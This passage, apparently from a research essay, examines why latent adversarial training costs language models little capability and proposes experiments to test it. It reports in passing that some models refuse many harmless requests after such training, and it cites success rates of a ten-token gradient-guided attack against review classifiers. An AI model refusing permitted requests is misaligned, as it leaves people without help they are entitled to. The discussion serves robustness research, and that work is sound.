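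They also asked whether fine-tuning on one task harms another more when the two rely on the same components. They report a positive correlation in every model, but the 24 task pairs in their table have a rank correlation of about −0.2 for Llama-2-7B. Training that model on one question-answering dataset cut its performance on one translation dataset by 88%, although the two shared only 3.5% of their important connections. Training it on restaurant and shop reviews cut its question-answering performance by 0.6%, and those two tasks shared 44.5% of their important connections.

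A further experiment gives better evidence. In the two smaller Llama and Qwen models, researchers froze the components that two tasks shared and trained only the rest on the first task. Performance on the second task was better than after full fine-tuning in all nine combinations tested, with relative improvements of 2% to 84%. Training the shared components therefore probably causes some of the damage. But the experiment did not include a comparison with freezing an equal number of random components, and training fewer weights might protect the second task regardless of which weights are trained.

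None of this training used an adversary or a retention term. It also greatly changed the models' behaviour on the trained tasks, whereas LAT often reinforces an answer the model already gives.

### Representational change and perplexity

If larger internal changes usually did more harm, CKA should predict how well each of many fine-tuned versions of one model performs on other text. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, provide such a comparison for Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned the model on scientific abstracts, news, YouTube comments or all of these combined. In some versions of the data, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives or all three with related words, such as "instructor" for "coach". Each altered version had a control that repeated the original sentences instead.

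The part of the experiment that used broader terms as replacements had 48 models, including the controls. Those whose final-layer representations had moved further from the original model's, as measured by CKA, tended to predict held-out text worse, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between distance moved and perplexity. They also tended to fit their training data better, with a correlation of −0.38 between distance moved and training loss.

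A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ranks, and part of that correlation may come from differences in the 48 models' training corpora rather than from representational change. The models trained on scientific abstracts had changed most, with an average CKA of 0.751 against 0.792 to 0.800 for the others, but they could well be worse at predicting news and YouTube comments simply because the style is so different. A correlation within each corpus would be more convincing.

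The part of speech is another confound. Models with all three kinds of word replaced had the lowest CKA (0.743), and models with only verbs replaced had the highest (0.810). But the controls, which were trained without replacements, followed a similar pattern, with a CKA of 0.760 for those matched to the models with all three and about 0.80 to 0.82 for the rest. So the choice of sentences and how often the training data repeat them must account for much of the difference. The controls had an average CKA of 0.796, and replacing words lowered this only to 0.786 or 0.773, depending on the source of the replacements. Most of the change in the representations came from further training of any kind, which illustrates why LAT needs a matched control.

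After further fine-tuning on seven classification tasks, the verb models improved most consistently, although they had stayed closest to the original. The models that changed most were neither the best nor the worst at everything. Iyer and Shani suggest that which information changes in a representation matters more than how much the representation changes.

### An explanation that needs no localization

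The losses from LAT might be small for a reason unrelated to where the change occurs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. The size of the weight changes, their sparsity and the rank of the gradient did not predict forgetting consistently. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task.

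They first tested this in a small image network, which they trained to tell odd digits from even ones. They tracked its accuracy on pictures of clothing to measure forgetting. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, and 71% in language models trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. When they trained the small network on labels chosen to solve the new task with the least possible divergence, it forgot less than with any other method they tried.

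If the same rule holds for LAT, refusal training should cause little capability loss, because a chat model already refuses most harmful requests and its unperturbed outputs hardly need to change. In an invented example, raising the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.99 gives a divergence of about 0.04, while unlearning that lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.25 gives about 0.95, more than twenty times as much. The rule concerns outputs, not hidden activations, so it could be true whether or not LAT's internal changes are localized.

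However, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between this divergence and the drop on other tasks, across several models, methods and datasets. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. It is also unclear what counts as the new task in LAT. The original and trained models behave very differently on perturbed activations, so including those cases would make the divergence much larger. Researchers could easily compute the divergence with and without those cases for existing LAT models, then check which version, if either, predicts the benchmark losses.

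### Where a robust update needs to act

A low-rank version of LAT shows how far one can confine the update and still get much of the robustness. He and colleagues froze the whole network and trained a small correction to the activations at a single layer:

```
h  →  h + Rᵀ ( A h + b − R h )
```

The matrix R defines 64 directions, and A and b determine the new values of the activation h along those directions. The rest of h doesn't change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction has about 0.007% as many parameters as the model.

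They tested the low-rank defence on classifiers, mainly one that judges whether film reviews are positive. A gradient-guided attack that appends ten tokens fooled the Llama classifier in 97% of cases with no defence, 15% with the low-rank defence, and 2% with ordinary LAT, which trains all the weights. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 98% with the low-rank defence and 95% with ordinary LAT.

In Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, the correction worked well in an early or middle layer, but placing it very late left the classifier much more vulnerable. He and colleagues explain that by the last layers the disturbance has already spread through the network, so a low-rank correction is less likely to remove it. The attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction applied only to the last token, and 26% when it covered the last 20. They prove that correcting only the last position can't generally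 block the attack, because attention brings in disturbed information from earlier positions.

So a useful defence can be localized by layer, direction and weights at the same time. This does not show that ordinary LAT localizes its changes when it can change the whole network. The low-rank defence is also not localized by input, since it applies the same correction to every text. Accuracy on unaltered reviews barely changed, but the classifiers were trained to classify reviews, and He and colleagues did not test any other task.

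Their design would still make change outside the target behaviour unusually easy to study in a chat model. Activations before the corrected layer would be identical to the original model's, and researchers could measure the direct change on, for example, a page of arithmetic by subtracting the uncorrected activation h from the corrected one. Switching the correction off would restore the original model exactly.

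### Restoring the original, layer by layer

For ordinary LAT, the most informative test would be to put parts of the original model back and see whether the lost answers return. In one version, researchers run a question through the original model, copy its residual stream at layer l into the LAT model at every token position, and let the LAT model's remaining layers finish the computation. The share of the loss that this recovers is

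```
recovered(l) = ( A_restored(l) − A_LAT ) / ( A_original − A_LAT )
```

where A stands for accuracy. Take Llama-3, whose MMLU score was 0.638 originally and 0.613 after LAT. If restoring the stream at layer 16 gave 0.632, the share recovered would be 0.019/0.025, or 76%. The first 16 layers would then account for about three quarters of the loss. With adapters on the attention and MLP parts only, the share has to be 0 at the embeddings and 1 after the last layer, so the useful information is in how it rises in between. A sudden jump would mean that the loss arises in a few layers. A gradual rise would mean that many layers contribute.

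Accuracy might also fall below the LAT model's own score, which would be the most revealing outcome. In the toy network, feeding the original hidden activation (3, 1) to the altered second layer gives −0.2 instead of 4, because that layer's weights are matched to activations that are rotated and ten times longer. A similar fall on unrelated questions would be evidence that LAT had made large changes in one part of the network and compensated for them in another, which kept the benchmark loss small.

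The second version restores the original weights one layer at a time by switching off that layer's adapters. If doing this at a single layer recovered most of the lost accuracy and left refusal intact, the loss would be localized to that layer and avoidable. Testing only single layers can mislead, because if the adapters at layers 10 and 11 each do enough damage to spoil an answer, switching off either one alone would not correct the answer. Researchers should therefore also switch off adapters cumulatively, from the first layer up and from the last layer down.

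These tests need many questions, since a loss of 0.025 is only 25 answers in 1,000. Looking only at questions that the LAT model newly gets wrong would be misleading, because some of those were near-ties, and almost any disturbance, even a random one, would turn some of them right again. Counting the answers that turn wrong as well, or applying the same procedure to a matched control, would correct for this. The Llama-2 model of Abbas and colleagues would be a convenient first subject because its adversary acted at only one layer.

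### Varying the adversary's strength

Another test is to train a series of LAT models that differ only in the perturbation bound ε, with several seeds at each bound. The series would start at ε = 0, which gives the matched control. For each model, researchers would measure how much activations drift on text far from the target, and the loss on questions about the same subjects.

| As ε rises | Loss rises | Loss stays flat |
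|---|---|---|
| Drift rises | Broad drift may be causing the loss | Later layers compensate for the drift or ignore it, so the second premise fails |
| Drift stays flat | A small change in an important direction, or more refusals, may be causing the loss | The adversary is not responsible, and any loss comes from the fine-tuning |

The top left result would fit the second premise best but wouldn't prove it. A stronger adversary could increase both quantities separately. For example, it could move the middle layers a lot and the final layer slightly, with only the final layer's change affecting the answers. Restoring the middle layers in the same models would show whether their drift affected the answers.

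### Comparing lost answers with kept ones

If broad drift reduces accuracy, activations should have moved further on the questions the model newly gets wrong than on those it still gets right. Researchers should match the two groups by the correct option's lead over the other options in the original model, because a small lead is easier to reverse. If training lowers the lead by 0.5 on every question, the model will get questions wrong where the lead was 0.4 but not where it was 3, even though the drift was the same for both.

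Researchers should also separate drift along the direction that raises a wrong option's score relative to the right one, which they can find from the gradient, from the rest of the drift. If questions the model newly gets wrong show more of both than questions it still gets right, extensive change probably causes the losses. If the two groups differ only in the first kind of drift, the losses come from a narrow change, and the rest of the drift doesn't harm these answers, however large it is.

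### Scoring refusals separately

All of these tests could give misleading results if refusals count as errors. Researchers should have the model answer in the normal chat format and sort its responses into correct, incorrect and refused. Using the same format, they should also record which option the model ranks highest.

If the LAT model refuses a chemistry question but still ranks the right option first, it has probably kept the knowledge and only become more likely to refuse. Moving the activations back along the direction associated with refusal should then restore the answer, and we could infer little from the result about how the model represents chemistry. If the model instead answers incorrectly without refusing, and moving the activations along that direction makes no difference, it has lost ability. Only losses of ability belong in the comparisons with drift. In models that refuse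 many harmless requests after LAT, removing the refusals could considerably change the size of the apparent capability loss.
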